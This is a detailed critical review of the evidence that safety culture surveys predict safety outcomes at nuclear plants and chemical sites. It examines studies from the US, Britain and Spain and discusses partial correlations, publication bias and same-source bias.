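In one of the more detailed results, ratings of management's commitment to safety correlated more strongly with later injuries (-0.30) than with earlier ones (-0.22), which favours culture as a cause. Some climate surveys include questions about how dangerous the job is, which can exaggerate the connection between culture and injuries because people in dangerous jobs have more accidents whatever their managers do. Groups' answers to such questions correlated at -0.47 with past injuries, though in only three small studies. None of the sample statements that Morrow and colleagues published is about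 the danger of the job.

Payne and colleagues used the same 2007 survey of one multinational chemical company as Bergman and colleagues, so the two sets of results are not independent. Payne and colleagues compared answers from 62 sites with the sites' records of spills, fires and property damage, which are closer to the concerns of a nuclear plant than falls and cuts. Sites whose staff agreed that "we do a good job of routine housekeeping" had fewer of the more serious spills and releases, with correlations of -0.28 for the year before the survey and -0.42 for the year after. Workers can see housekeeping for themselves, which may be why this statement had stronger correlations than most. For many of the other statements, the correlations before and after the survey were almost identical, as one would expect if the sites' records hardly changed between the two years.

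Bergman and colleagues studied how soon a climate score goes out of date. They compared 7,467 people's answers to eight questions at 42 sites with more than 14,000 incidents in the two years before and the two years after the survey. They adjusted for the danger of each site's chemical processes, its region and several other characteristics. For incidents that caused recordable injuries or at least $10,000 of damage, the score explained an extra 11% of the variation between sites in the first month after the survey. This fell to 5% over the first three months and 2% over the first four. They conclude that the score stops predicting these incidents after three months, and advise companies to survey staff at least every quarter.

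That conclusion is too precise for the data. The authors interpreted any contribution of 1% or more, but with 42 sites and about eight control variables, a column of random numbers would add around 2% on average. The result for the first month would pass a conventional significance test by itself, but it comes from one of 96 regressions. For minor incidents, which were more common, the score added a steady 3 to 6% over nearly every period up to two years. A survey's usefulness may well fade faster for serious incidents, but this study doesn't show that it takes three months.

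Sites in the study that had reported more "learning events", the company's term for situations worth reporting so that others could learn from them, over the previous year or two had a worse climate. These reports explained 11 to 13% of the variation in climate scores, while the scores explained about 1% or less of the variation in later reports. This difference is the study's clearest sign of reverse causation, but reporting was voluntary, so the counts also reflect how willing people were to report.

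The nuclear scores remained related to performance beyond the first few months, into 2011, so they probably reflect lasting differences between plants more than a passing mood.

Studies that survey the same groups several times are better evidence about cause. Morrow and colleagues describe one by Neal and Griffin (2006), which followed work groups for five years. A group's safety climate predicted its members' later motivation to work safely, motivation influenced their behaviour, and behaviour predicted accidents the following year. Climate did not directly predict the following year's accidents. Bergman and colleagues add that accidents did not predict later climate either, and that climate in the second year was related to accidents in the fifth but not in the third or fourth. That correlation is probably chance, because a real effect would be unlikely to skip two years.

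The Swedish tunnel study also found that climate affected later behaviour, and some evidence that behaviour affected climate. Its weakness is that workers reported their own behaviour, and someone who has just described the site as safety-conscious may not want to admit to taking shortcuts there. The study of 13 offshore installations by Mearns and others found much stronger correlations in the first year than in the second.

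Overall, these studies give reasonable support to the idea that safety climate affects how people say they work, but much weaker support to the idea that it affects accidents. Cooper and Phillips (2004), in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, complained that researchers had struggled for 25 years to demonstrate a link between climate and safety performance. Later authors have often been less cautious. *How is safety climate formed* (2019) cites several meta-analyses as showing that climate is a robust predictor, and calls it "essential" to strengthen employees' perceptions to reduce hazards, which works only if those perceptions affect hazards.

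### The plant's earlier record as a control

With data for both 2010 and 2011, Morrow and colleagues could have checked whether the survey added anything to a plant's existing record. The simplest way is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely the survey score and the 2011 outcome would be related among plants with the same outcome in 2010:

partial r = (r₂ − r₁ × s) / √((1 − r₁²) × (1 − s²))

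Here r₁ and r₂ are the survey's correlations with the outcome in 2010 and 2011, and s is the outcome's stability, the correlation between its values in those two years. The paper doesn't report stabilities, so the values of s used here are assumptions.

For scrams, a stability of 0.4 is a reasonable guess. Luck accounts for so much of the variation that even if no plant's underlying rate had changed, two years' counts would probably correlate at only about 0.35. With s at 0.4, the calculation is:

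partial r = (-0.27 + 0.37 × 0.4) / √(0.863 × 0.84) = -0.122 / 0.851 = -0.14

Controlling for the earlier scrams removes about half of the correlation. The 95% interval for the remaining correlation runs from -0.38 to 0.11, so the survey may have added no information beyond a count of the scrams in 2010.

The chemistry index should be more stable because impurities and corrosion depend on equipment and routines that change slowly. If we assume a stability of 0.7, its partial correlation is -0.38, with an interval from -0.57 to -0.14.

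The next table gives the same calculation for the seven outcomes that were significantly related to the overall score in 2011. The threshold for significance is again about 0.25.

| Outcome in 2011 | Original correlation | Stability 0.2 | Stability 0.4 | Stability 0.6 | Stability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams | -0.27 | -0.22 | -0.14 | -0.06 | 0.05 |
| Problem identification findings | -0.27 | -0.22 | -0.14 | -0.06 | 0.05 |
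| Substantive cross-cutting issues | -0.26 | -0.22 | -0.19 | -0.16 | -0.13 |
| Action matrix column | -0.30 | -0.27 | -0.23 | -0.21 | -0.20 |
| Allegations | -0.36 | -0.33 | -0.31 | -0.30 | -0.33 |
| Forced loss rate | -0.31 | -0.30 | -0.29 | -0.31 | -0.37 |
| Chemistry index | -0.45 | -0.42 | -0.39 | -0.37 | -0.41 |

Allegations, forced losses and the chemistry index remain significant at every stability in the table. This supports the survey more than the result for scrams does, but it arises because all three correlations were stronger in 2011 than in 2010, and in that case no positive stability can reduce the partial correlation to zero. The increases may be due to chance. The result for allegations also depends on the site that had 66 of them in 2010. If that site had an average survey score, leaving it out would weaken the partial correlation to about -0.2 at a stability of 0.4.

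The chemical company's data allow the same test without any assumption. Site scores correlated at -0.23 with minor incidents in the year before the survey and -0.21 with those in the year after, and the two years of incidents correlated at 0.90. Controlling for the earlier incidents, the correlation between scores and later incidents is -0.01, so the survey would have added practically nothing to a forecast of the next year's minor incidents based on the previous year's records.

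The calculation for nuclear plants controls for 2010 figures, which include nearly five months after the survey closed, so it also removes events that the survey may have predicted. The twelve months before the survey would be a fairer baseline, and INPO and the NRC have the records to use it.

Culture could have an effect even if the partial correlation were close to zero. If a weak culture caused scrams in both 2010 and 2011, controlling for the 2010 scrams removes part of that effect.

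A strong partial correlation would not prove that culture affects performance either, because one year's count is a poor summary of a plant's record. For example, suppose each plant has a fixed scram rate that culture does not influence, and staff who have watched their plant for years give answers that correlate at -0.6 with that rate. If each year's count has a reliability of 0.35, the survey would correlate at about -0.35 with any one year's scrams. After controlling for that year's scrams, it would still correlate at -0.26 with the next year's. The survey would help forecast scrams because the answers draw on many years of experience, but changing the culture would not prevent any.

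### A study that could separate the explanations

Researchers would need to survey the same plants several times and fit what they call a cross-lagged model. In its simplest form it consists of two equations:

scrams next year = a × scrams this year + b × score this year

score next year = c × score this year + d × scrams this year

The coefficient b will be negative if low scores lead to more scrams, and d will be negative if scrams lower the scores. Both effects can exist, and the model can estimate them together.

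A lasting common cause would bias the estimates from this version of the model. A plant that is short of money for ten years will have low scores and many scrams throughout, which can make both b and d negative even if neither measure affects the other. The usual remedy is to compare each plant with its own average, to see whether unusually low scores precede years with unusually many scrams. This takes at least three rounds of the survey, preferably more. The tunnel study had four rounds, seven months apart. Although 85 to 95% of the staff responded each time, only 82 of the 289 people took part in all four, because construction crews come and go. Nuclear plants have steadier workforces, so they would suit such a study better.

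Each site would have to survey far more people than in 2010. Suppose a plant's true score typically changes by 0.1 points from one year to the next. With 46 respondents per site, the measured changes would have a reliability of only about 0.28, so most of the variation in them would be noise. With 400 respondents per site, the reliability would be about 0.77. A short questionnaire would make this easier, and Bergman and colleagues used only eight questions. Surveying every quarter would also show whether scores drop straight after a scram and then recover, or fall slowly beforehand.

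Researchers could also compare plants that got a new site manager with similar plants that did not. Branch and Olson found that deliberate attempts to change a culture often fail, so researchers can't count on a company to produce a large change, but site managers retire or take other jobs every year. If culture drives performance, survey answers should improve first and events should become less frequent later. If the answers improve only after events decline, staff are probably responding to results. Researchers should leave out managers who lost their jobs after a bad year, since a bad year is partly bad luck and the next one would probably have been better anyway. They would also have to record what else the new manager changed, such as the maintenance budget.

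The people who judge the outcomes should not know the survey results or the plant's reputation. For example, reviewers could read event reports with the plant names removed and decide whether human error was a cause. Test records for backup generators would need less judgement.

The hardest problem is what to do with the scores during the study. A manager who sees a low score may fix the problem and prevent the expected scrams, which would make the survey look like a poor predictor. Keeping the scores secret would avoid this but leave a troubled plant without a warning. One compromise would be to randomly assign plants to get their results either immediately or six months later, but to report any alarmingly low score immediately. Comparing the two groups would also show whether telling managers their scores reduces events.

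## Other evidence from US nuclear organisations

One earlier study of American nuclear plants tested both directions of cause with a delay of a year, though without a questionnaire.

### Complaints to the regulator as a measure of culture

Joe and Blackwood (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture*, an Idaho National Laboratory study for the NRC, examined whether human error at a plant is associated with a poor environment for raising concerns. The NRC defines a good environment as one in which employees feel encouraged to raise safety concerns, with their managers and with the NRC, without fear of retaliation. The researchers measured this by the number of allegations about each of 64 sites in the NRC's database from 2001 to 2004, and did not ask any employees about it. They measured human error by counting the human performance problems that the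 NRC or the plants had documented.

This study used allegations to measure culture, whereas Morrow and colleagues later used them as an outcome. Allegations are an awkward measure of culture because, under the NRC's definition, staff in a good environment feel free to go to the regulator. A high count could therefore mean that workers distrust their managers or that they are confident nobody will punish them.

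The analysis was better than the measure. The researchers used log-Poisson regression, which suits counts, to predict each year's allegations from the previous year's human performance problems, controlling for the previous year's allegations. They then swapped the two variables and repeated the analysis. They reported the results as Wald statistics. A Wald statistic is the square of an estimated effect divided by its standard error, and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 0.05 level.

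| Years | Earlier problems predicting later allegations | Earlier allegations predicting later problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 to 2002 | 3.94 | 5.68 |
| 2002 to 2003 | Not given | 12.18 |
| 2003 to 2004 | 7.64 | 10.21 |

The paper reports that problems predicted allegations "most of the time", so the missing value was probably not significant. Taken at face value, the table suggests that problems and allegations each lead to more of the other, but it doesn't show how much more. A Wald statistic measures how sure we can be of an effect, and the paper gives no effect sizes. A site with twice as many problems might have had 5% more allegations the next year, or 50% more. The statistic is also squared, which removes the sign, and the paper never states the direction of the effect, though presumably more problems went with more allegations.

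Allegations also vary much more than a Poisson model assumes, and the paper doesn't mention a correction. In 2010, even without the site that had 66, their variance was about 2.5 times the mean. Controlling for earlier allegations removes some of the excess, but if the remaining variance was twice the mean, the correct Wald statistics would be half as large. Both values in the middle column would then fall below the threshold. If the same applied to human performance problems, two of the three values in the last column would stay above it.

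Joe and Blackwood added up the problems at all of a site's reactors, so a site with three reactors and 2,000 staff will have more errors and more complaints than a site with one reactor and 700. One earlier year of allegations is too noisy to remove this effect of size completely. The NRC also follows up allegations, sometimes with inspections, and inspectors looking into a complaint may document human errors they would otherwise have missed. Joe and Blackwood called their work preliminary and asked for better data. Their study suggests that complaints may contain some information about later errors, but it can't show whether a questionnaire does.

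### An ideal culture without plant data

The Utility Service Alliance, a group of nuclear operators, supplied the 73-statement survey that Ken Koves adapted in 2010, and had earlier tried out a different questionnaire. Its *Nuclear Plant Optimal Culture Report* (2004) concludes that an organisation's culture affects its performance and that it is possible to identify the best culture for a nuclear plant.

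The alliance asked 123 employees at four plants to fill in the Organizational Culture Inventory, a commercial questionnaire about twelve styles of behaviour. The employees described the behaviour that a plant *should* expect of its staff. They most wanted a "humanistic-encouraging" style, in which people support one another, listen and resolve conflicts constructively. A team of ten plant leaders, three people from INPO and three consultants then reviewed the resulting profile over two days. Two focus groups reviewed it again, and the alliance checked it against INPO's principles.

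This process, which the alliance called validation, established only that nuclear managers and staff largely agree about what a good workplace is like. Staff at a badly run plant would probably describe much the same ideal. None of the steps compared the culture at the four plants with their scrams, inspection findings or other results, so there is no effect size to report. A test of whether culture predicts safety would have used the behaviour that people experienced at each plant. It would also have needed many more plants, because with only four, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant.

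Human Synergistics sells the inventory, holds the copyright on it and hosts the report on its website, but the Utility Service Alliance wrote the report. In it, the Alliance calls the inventory "highly reliable and valid" for identifying the best nuclear culture. That endorsement is valuable to Human Synergistics, but agreement about an ideal culture can't support it.

In the "oppositional" style, people confront and criticise one another. The review team wanted moderately more of it than the original 123 employees had asked for, and both focus groups suggested slightly more than the review team did. These preferences fit the survey result for questioning attitude, but they are opinions about what plants need.

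Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory had used what appears to be the same inventory at two nuclear plants by 1992, according to J.N. Sorensen's 2002 review for the NRC. They chose both plants for their excellent safety records and reported no performance data for either.

### A waste contractor at Hanford

Washington River Protection Solutions managed 177 underground tanks of radioactive and chemical waste at the Hanford site in Washington State. Oak Ridge Associated Universities surveyed the contractor's workforce in 2017 and 2020. In a 2023 *Safety Science* paper, Davyda Hammond and three colleagues compared the answers with 29 of the contractor's own performance indicators. The full article is an appendix to a guide for other contractors by King and Hammond (2023), *Interpretive Guide to "Understanding the relationship between safety culture and safety performance"*. King and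 Hammond write that the benefit of the research is to "validate an accepted belief in the safety domain". Oak Ridge Associated Universities developed the survey, paid for the research and employed two of the paper's four authors.

The survey was thorough. Everyone received an invitation, on paper if they had no computer, and 1,529 people (57%) replied in 2017 and 1,722 (66%) in 2020. They rated 39 standard statements based largely on INPO's traits, which the researchers combined into four factors. The indicators included injuries, radioactive contamination, emergency drills, the backlog of unresolved problems and missed medical appointments. The article describes missed appointments as a way of tracking costs, not safety.

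The article reports 424 correlations between the four factors and the indicators, using monthly and quarterly figures for two periods. Only 17 (4%) are significant. We would expect about 21 if culture and performance were unrelated.

It is also unclear what the researchers correlated. The survey recorded each person's department, so they could have compared departments, but the published statistics imply that each case was a month or a quarter. A survey taken once gives only one score per factor, which can't be correlated with 21 monthly figures, and the article doesn't explain where the other scores came from. Neither organisation could share its raw data with the other, and the researchers acknowledge that they analysed the data "without direct context".

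The article also reports 106 regressions, each predicting one indicator from the four factors. Like the nine-factor regressions in the 2010 industry survey, these would show some fit even with random numbers, and the fit looks excellent when there are few cases. With four predictors and seven quarters of data, the expected R² from random numbers is 4/6, or 0.67. The table compares the average reported R² with that expected value.

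| Figures used | Cases | Average R² | R² expected from random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, first period | 7 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Quarterly, second period | 9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Monthly, first period | 21 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Monthly, second period | 28 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The averages are almost exactly what we would expect from random numbers. Three of the quarterly regressions fit nearly perfectly, with R² values of 0.998 or more, which is unusual even with so few cases. These regressions concern drills, problems the contractor found itself, and "self-revealing" problems, which are immediately obvious, such as a burst pipe. None of the three was significant in the second period.

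Some of the significant results also have the wrong sign. Better scores for leadership and communication went with more self-revealing problems. The authors suggest that visits from senior managers distract people, or that trust in managers makes staff complacent. Either could be true, but a researcher who accepts such explanations can count a result in either direction as evidence that culture matters. The authors conclude that the data support their hypothesis of a link between culture and performance, but their tables don't justify that conclusion.

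Even a clear result would have provided little evidence about prediction, because 42 of the 50 months of data came before the survey the authors matched them with.

Comparing the two periods directly is more informative. Scores on the four factors rose by 0.4 to 2.3% between the surveys. First-aid cases fell from an average of 7.9 a month to 5.7, and missed medical appointments from 60 to 35, while self-revealing problems rose slightly, from 6.5 to 7.1. The fall in first-aid cases is larger than chance would usually produce. But the contractor introduced several safety and communication programmes in these years, any of which could have improved both the survey scores and the injury figures. The comparison also covers only one change at one organisation.

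The study therefore provides little evidence about power plants. A tank farm has no reactor to scram, but the main problem is that the study never compares one organisation with another. To be useful as an early warning, a survey has to distinguish between organisations or show that a falling score precedes trouble.

Oak Ridge Associated Universities has better data for such a test. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* covers 23 evaluations in which 21,059 people (65% of the workforces) completed a 39-statement survey, but it includes no figures for events. If the evaluations covered 23 separate organisations, a correlation would have to reach about 0.41 to be statistically significant, and the test would detect a true correlation of 0.25 only about one time in five. It would still be more useful than another month-by-month comparison at one contractor, and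 the high response rate would make each organisation's score more reliable than the 2010 scores.

### Analyses that INPO did not publish

At the November 2010 meeting of the NRC's advisory committee, Koves and committee member Mario Bonaca mentioned several other attempts to relate culture to performance. The NRC's published transcript contains almost everything outsiders know about them.

| Analysis | Plants | Result as described in 2010 |
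|---|---|---|
| Studies that Bonaca took part in "years ago" | Not stated | No correlation |
| INPO's organisational effectiveness survey, early analysis | Not stated | No correlations |
| INPO's organisational effectiveness survey, later analyses | Fewer than 63 | Correlations very similar to those in the 2010 survey |
| A vendor's survey, about 2008 | Not stated | A "passive culture" factor correlated best |

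Koves may have been right to blame INPO's early failure on its method of analysis. Analysts who treat individual employees as separate cases, or who average together unrelated statements, could easily miss a real relationship across plants. But if the result depends on the method, readers need to know how many methods the analysts tried before finding a relationship, and Koves gave no details.

He also told the committee that if the 2010 survey had shown no correlations, people would have said that either the idea of safety culture or the survey was "hogwash". Yet INPO had already obtained such a result and had drawn neither conclusion. People commonly accept a positive result but look for mistakes in a negative one, so a hypothesis can hardly fail.

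Publication bias is the distortion that occurs when positive findings are more likely to be published than negative ones. Suppose the true correlation between survey scores and scrams is -0.10, and many teams each study 63 sites. About one team in eight will find a significant correlation in the expected direction. If only those teams publish, the average published correlation will be about -0.31, three times the true figure, even if no one made an error or acted dishonestly.

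The unpublished studies could change our estimate a lot. If INPO's early analysis was as large as the 2010 survey and found correlations averaging 0.05 in the expected direction, combining it with the 2010 average of about 0.26 would give an average of about 0.16. The survey score would then share less than 3% of its variance with a typical outcome.

The missing negative results don't prove that there is no relationship, because small studies often miss a real one. A study of 30 sites would miss a true correlation of 0.25 about three times in four. Some of INPO's unpublished results are also positive, so negative results aren't the only ones missing. The vendor's survey is hard to weigh because "correlated best" could mean a correlation of 0.5 or 0.2.

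Commercial interests probably make the problem worse. Companies that sell culture surveys have little reason to publish evidence that the surveys don't predict safety, and operators don't want outsiders to see their scores.

INPO is better placed than anyone else to show whether the 2010 result was typical. It surveyed staff before each of its plant evaluations, so it may already have repeated scores for the same plants, which Morrow and colleagues asked for. It could publish the correlations from every round without naming the plants.

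### Two reviews, eleven years apart

Sorensen reviewed the evidence in 2002 and found more of it in the chemical industry than in nuclear power, mainly because chemical plants have enough accidents to count. In one study, Ian Donald and David Canter surveyed ten plants owned by one company and found that nine of their ten measures of safety attitudes were related to accident rates. But the chemical evidence was not especially strong. The accident rates in that study came from the same questionnaires as the attitudes, so the accidents may have shaped the answers.

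American nuclear researchers had mostly studied how plants were organised. Pacific Northwest Laboratory began work for the NRC in the early 1980s and found that plants with more levels of management tended to have more hardware failures but comply better with regulations. Plants whose operators did well in examinations did not have significantly fewer reportable events caused by staff error. The researchers had not measured culture. Sorensen concluded that statistical evidence clearly linking culture to safe operation was "surprisingly rare, especially within the nuclear industry", and that supporters of the idea relied partly on assuming that a plant with few accidents must have a good culture.

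Cole, Stevens-Adams and Wenner (2013) are more sceptical about the whole field in the later review, *A Literature Review of Safety Culture*. They covered many industries for Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, and found few studies that compared culture with injury rates or other measures of safety. They called the relationship between culture and performance "tenuous at best". In their view, existing surveys describe how employees see their workplace at one moment but poorly predict how the organisation will perform.

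That judgement is harsher than the meta-analyses that had appeared since 2002 suggest, as they found average correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.4. The disagreement is partly about words, since someone could reasonably call a correlation of 0.25 either tenuous or well established. Cole and colleagues make a stronger criticism when they say that most studies don't describe any attempt to improve a culture, or don't measure whether the attempt changed anything.

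Both reviewers had to rely mainly on what researchers had chosen to release, so even their cautious conclusions may be too favourable.

The main new US studies since 2013 are the 2014 paper on the industry survey, which addresses part of Sorensen's complaint, and the Hanford study. The Hanford researchers measured culture before and after a series of improvements, as Cole and colleagues wanted, but they studied only one contractor and had no comparison group.

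## Evidence from European nuclear plants

British and Spanish researchers have surveyed more nuclear workers than the 2010 American study did. They have compared survey scores with workers' past accidents, workers' opinions of how safely they and their employers perform, and inspectors' ratings, but they have not published a comparison of plants' average scores with later events at those plants. No published study from Finland, Sweden, Switzerland, Germany, Belgium, France or Central Europe appears to make that comparison either.

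### Past accidents at British plants

*Assessment of safety culture at a nuclear reprocessing plant* (Lee, 1998) surveyed 5,296 people at Sellafield, a site in north-west England that reprocessed used nuclear fuel. They filled in a questionnaire of 172 statements during their monthly team briefings. Lee sorted the statements into 38 factors and compared respondents' accidents with their scores on the 19 factors that accounted for the most variation in the answers. According to Sorensen's 2002 review for the NRC, respondents reported these accidents themselves, and an accident counted if it kept them off work for three or more days.

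Sixteen of the 19 attitudes were related to accidents. People with more favourable attitudes, such as confidence in the safety procedures, satisfaction with their training and contentment with their job, had had fewer accidents. The three exceptions were how clear people found the safety rules, and how efficient and how necessary they found the permit-to-work system, which requires staff to get written permission before a hazardous job.

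With more than 5,000 respondents, even a weak relationship is statistically significant. If 5% of them had had an accident, a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation between the average attitudes of workers who had and hadn't had one would be significant at the 0.05 level, and a difference of a fifth would be significant at the 0.001 level. If the difference was a fifth, a worker whose attitude was one standard deviation worse than average would have about a 6% chance of having had an accident, compared with 5% overall.

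Differences between jobs could also produce this result. Suppose 1,000 office workers average 6 on an attitude and 1,000 fitters average 5. If accidents happen at random to 1% of the office workers and 5% of the fitters, the people who had accidents will average about 5.2 and everyone else about 5.5, even though attitude had no effect on accidents in either job. One of Lee's 16 attitudes was how risky people considered their work, which depends heavily on the job.

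Lee and Harrison (2000), in *Assessing safety culture in nuclear power stations*, used a 120-statement questionnaire at three power stations. Of its 28 factors, 24 correlated with at least one of nine measures of accident history. A factor unrelated to accidents would have about a 37% chance of correlating significantly with at least one of nine independent measures, so about 10 of 28 unrelated factors would do so by chance. The 24 found is well above that, so there was probably a real relationship, but the count doesn't show how strong it was.

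Both studies compare individual workers' attitudes with accidents those workers had already had, and the accidents may have lowered their opinion of the safety procedures. Neither study could test whether a survey predicts a plant's safety record, because one covered a single site, Sellafield, and the other only three power stations. Even if survey scores were unrelated to accident rates, three stations would fall in exactly the expected order one time in six.

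### A questionnaire for the British regulator

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator, commissioned a new survey in 2022. Shaw (2023), in *Development of a safety culture model and measure*, writes that ONR saw limitations in existing surveys, some of which might not predict safety outcomes well. Siegl and colleagues developed the replacement, NISCI, at Alliance Manchester Business School. In the final version, people rate 60 statements from 1 to 5. The statements are grouped into six dimensions and 15 sub-dimensions.

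The averages in the table come from the 3,480 people who took the second trial survey in April 2023. The last column gives the standard deviation of the organisations' scores for the sub-dimensions in each row, from ONR's *A Practical Guide for Enhancing Safety Culture* (2025).

| Dimension | Sample statement | Average | Spread between organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior leadership | "Senior leaders make changes based on safety feedback" | 3.77 | 0.21 to 0.29 |
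| Line management | "My line manager asks for ideas to improve safety" | 4.12 | 0.16 to 0.20 |
| Immersion | "I feel valued at work" | 3.79 | 0.20 to 0.31 |
| Accountability | "People at this organisation get away with poor safety behaviour" (reversed) | 3.44 | 0.25 to 0.33 |
| Challenge | "If something seems unsafe, I stop and question why" | 4.40 | 0.10 to 0.14 |
| Reporting | "Safety concerns are acted on as soon as they are raised" | 3.80 | 0.15 to 0.32 |

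The Challenge dimension is very similar to questioning attitude, which had the most notable correlations in the American survey. But the American statements were about what personnel at the plant do, while most of the sample British statements are about what the respondent does. British workers rated themselves very highly, and scores hardly differ between organisations. The American factor for personal responsibility had the same weakness, so the British version of questioning attitude may predict less than the American one.

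Siegl and colleagues considered validating the survey against accident and incident data, but reasonably decided not to. Serious events were too rare, and organisations recorded their safety data in different ways. Each organisation's incident count would also depend on how readily its staff reported problems and on its relationship with the regulator. The researchers asked ONR and the organisations for a measure that would allow a fair comparison, but found none.

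The British study asked respondents to rate their organisation's safety performance and their own. The six culture dimensions accounted for 48% of the variance in the ratings of organisations and 17% of the variance in people's ratings of themselves. With 3,480 respondents and six predictors, hardly any of this is due to overfitting, which inflated the nine-factor regressions in the American study. The 48% is not comparable with the 8% of variance that the American survey score shared, on average, with plant outcomes, because in the British study the same people supplied both the culture scores and the outcome.

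### Two answers from one person

Two questionnaire answers from the same person tend to correlate even when the things they describe are unrelated. Some people agree with almost any statement, and others avoid the ends of the scale. Someone in a bad mood may rate everything lower. People also like their answers to appear consistent. Researchers call the resulting error same-source bias, or common method bias.

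A simple model shows how large this error can be. Suppose a share b of the variance in each of two ratings comes from the respondent's general outlook, and the rest comes from what the respondent is supposed to be rating. The observed correlation is then:

observed r = (1 − b) × true r + b

If b is 0.30 and culture is unrelated to performance, the two ratings will still correlate at 0.30. If the true correlation is 0.20, the observed one will be 0.44, and the shared variance will appear to be 19% instead of 4%.

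The British figure of 48% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.69. If outlook accounted for half the variance in each rating, the true correlation would be about 0.38, which would explain 14% of the variance. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how much of the variance outlook accounts for in this survey.

Some of the survey statements also overlap with the outcome. One of the sub-dimensions most strongly related to both performance ratings was "informed compliance", which includes the statement "There is a high level of compliance with procedures." People who rate their organisation's safety performance are probably thinking partly of whether staff follow procedures, in which case the survey and the ratings partly measure the same thing.

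Siegl and colleagues argue that the survey explains more of the variance in organisational performance than in individual performance because it captures perceptions that coworkers share. But the same result would appear if people's general opinion of their employer affected their answers about its culture and performance more than their answers about themselves.

The researchers could check this with their existing data by randomly splitting the respondents at each organisation into two halves, then comparing one half's average score for culture with the other half's average score for performance. This would stop individual respondents' moods or answering habits from producing a correlation. A reputation known throughout the organisation could still produce one, and there would be only 15 pairs of averages to compare.

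Self-reports have some value because a technician may be the only person who knows about a skipped check. But a study that relies on them needs a second source for at least some of the behaviour, such as supervisors' observations or maintenance records. The American correlation with scrams avoids same-source bias because plants count scrams independently of the survey.

### Inspectors as a second source

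One outcome in the British study came from people who had not taken the survey. Sixty-seven ONR inspectors rated the participating organisations they had worked with in the previous five years, giving 186 ratings, or about 12 per organisation. For each rating, they indicated how far they agreed with eleven statements, for example that the organisation maintained its equipment carefully and that it responded well to emergencies.

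The researchers split the 15 organisations into high and low performers at the average rating, 3.29 out of 5. Staff at the high performers gave significantly better answers on all six dimensions. When the researchers used three groups instead, the low group scored below the other two on every dimension. The high group scored above the medium group only on senior leadership, accountability and reporting.

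This is the best evidence in the study, because inspectors don't share the staff's answering habits. But the inspectors were judging up to five years of past experience, so their ratings don't test whether the survey predicts later safety. Several of the statements they rated were also about culture or relations with ONR. One, that the organisation's decisions show safety is the top priority, could easily appear in a staff survey. Two others were about how open the organisation was with ONR and how quickly it responded to ONR's feedback. Only one was about the organisation's accident record.

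The main report doesn't give the size of the differences between the groups. It also doesn't specify whether the significance tests treated the 3,480 people or the 15 organisations as the cases. A difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation would be significant if the cases were people, but if they were organisations, the high and low groups would have to differ by more than one standard deviation of the organisations' scores.

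The organisations also did very different work. They included operators of reactors, fuel plants, waste stores, defence sites and sites under decommissioning, and one was still building its plant. A company with no radioactive material yet could easily have happier staff and more satisfied inspectors than one cleaning up decades of waste.

The number of respondents may also matter. The average score for senior leaders' communication is 3.80 across all 3,480 respondents, but 3.99 in ONR's guide, which counts each organisation equally regardless of how many people responded. The second average can be higher only if organisations with more respondents tended to score lower. The guide's averages are higher for all 15 sub-dimensions, typically by about 70% of the standard deviation between organisations. If the standard deviation of the number of respondents per organisation equalled its average,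 this gap would imply a correlation of about -0.7 between an organisation's number of respondents and its score.

The number of respondents from each organisation probably depends partly on its size. If inspectors tend to find more problems at large, complicated sites, size could explain much of the difference between high and low performers. The researchers' report doesn't mention any adjustment for size or type of work.

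### Wide use before a test against events

ONR released software for running the survey in June 2025. Its announcement, *New safety culture measurement tool developed for Britain's nuclear industry* (2025), says the tool "can predict safety performance" when organisations use it alongside other data. ONR's *Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI)* more accurately says that the scores can predict how staff and inspectors rate performance, but nobody has shown that they predict later outcomes.

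By June 2026 more than half of Britain's licensed nuclear sites had adopted the survey, according to ONR's *Improving nuclear safety culture with the Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory* (2026). ONR does not treat the results as a regulatory judgement. But the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which reviewed British nuclear regulation, recommended that company boards assess and manage their safety culture, and named this survey as one way to do it. Boards may therefore start to rely on the scores before anyone has compared them with later events.

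Wide use will at least create the data for a proper test. ONR keeps the answers for 15 years for research, although its policy is not to give inspectors any results that identify an organisation. An independent team could still match the scores to later inspection results and publish only the correlations, much as Idaho National Laboratory worked with masked site names in 2010. Withholding the scores from inspectors would also improve the test, because the scores could not influence their judgements.

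The sample would still be small, because only 17 organisations run Britain's 35 licensed sites. With 17 cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant, and a true correlation of 0.25 would produce a significant result only about one time in six. Using the sites as cases would roughly double that chance, but few of the events that could be counted happen at both waste stores and reactors.

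### Spanish questionnaires

Researchers at the University of Valencia have done much of the European work on what these questionnaires measure. They tested the International Atomic Energy Agency's model of safety culture in a study first published in 2013 and later included in *Safety Culture Assessment in High Reliability Organizations* (López de Castro Urra, 2017). The model has five parts: safety is a recognised value, leadership for safety is clear, accountability for safety is clear, safety is part of every activity, and the organisation keeps learning about safety. The group surveyed 468 workers at a Spanish nuclear plant and found that one dimension fitted their answers better than the model's five.

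A plant that bases its survey on this model therefore can't safely conclude from the scores that its leadership is strong but its accountability is weak. Both scores may mostly reflect the same general opinion, as they seem to in the American survey. Siegl and colleagues built a new survey partly because they considered earlier ones based on the agency's models problematic.

The Valencia group then developed its own survey, the Safety Culture Enactment Questionnaire. Its 21 statements cover strategic decisions, personnel practices such as training, and daily work. They focus on whether the plant acts as if safety matters, because almost every nuclear company says that safety matters. *The Safety Culture Enactment Questionnaire (SCEQ)*, by Tomás, Gracia and colleagues, describes its use with 533 employees at two Spanish plants in 2008 and 598 at the same plants in 2014.

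In 2014 the employees also filled in questionnaires about safety climate, job satisfaction, satisfaction with safety and their own risky behaviour. The answers correlated as the researchers expected, but they all came from the same people, so same-source bias could account for part of the result. The study also can't show whether the safer plant had the higher score. It covered only two plants, both belonging to one company, and a correlation between two plants is always exactly 1 or -1 unless they tie on either measure.

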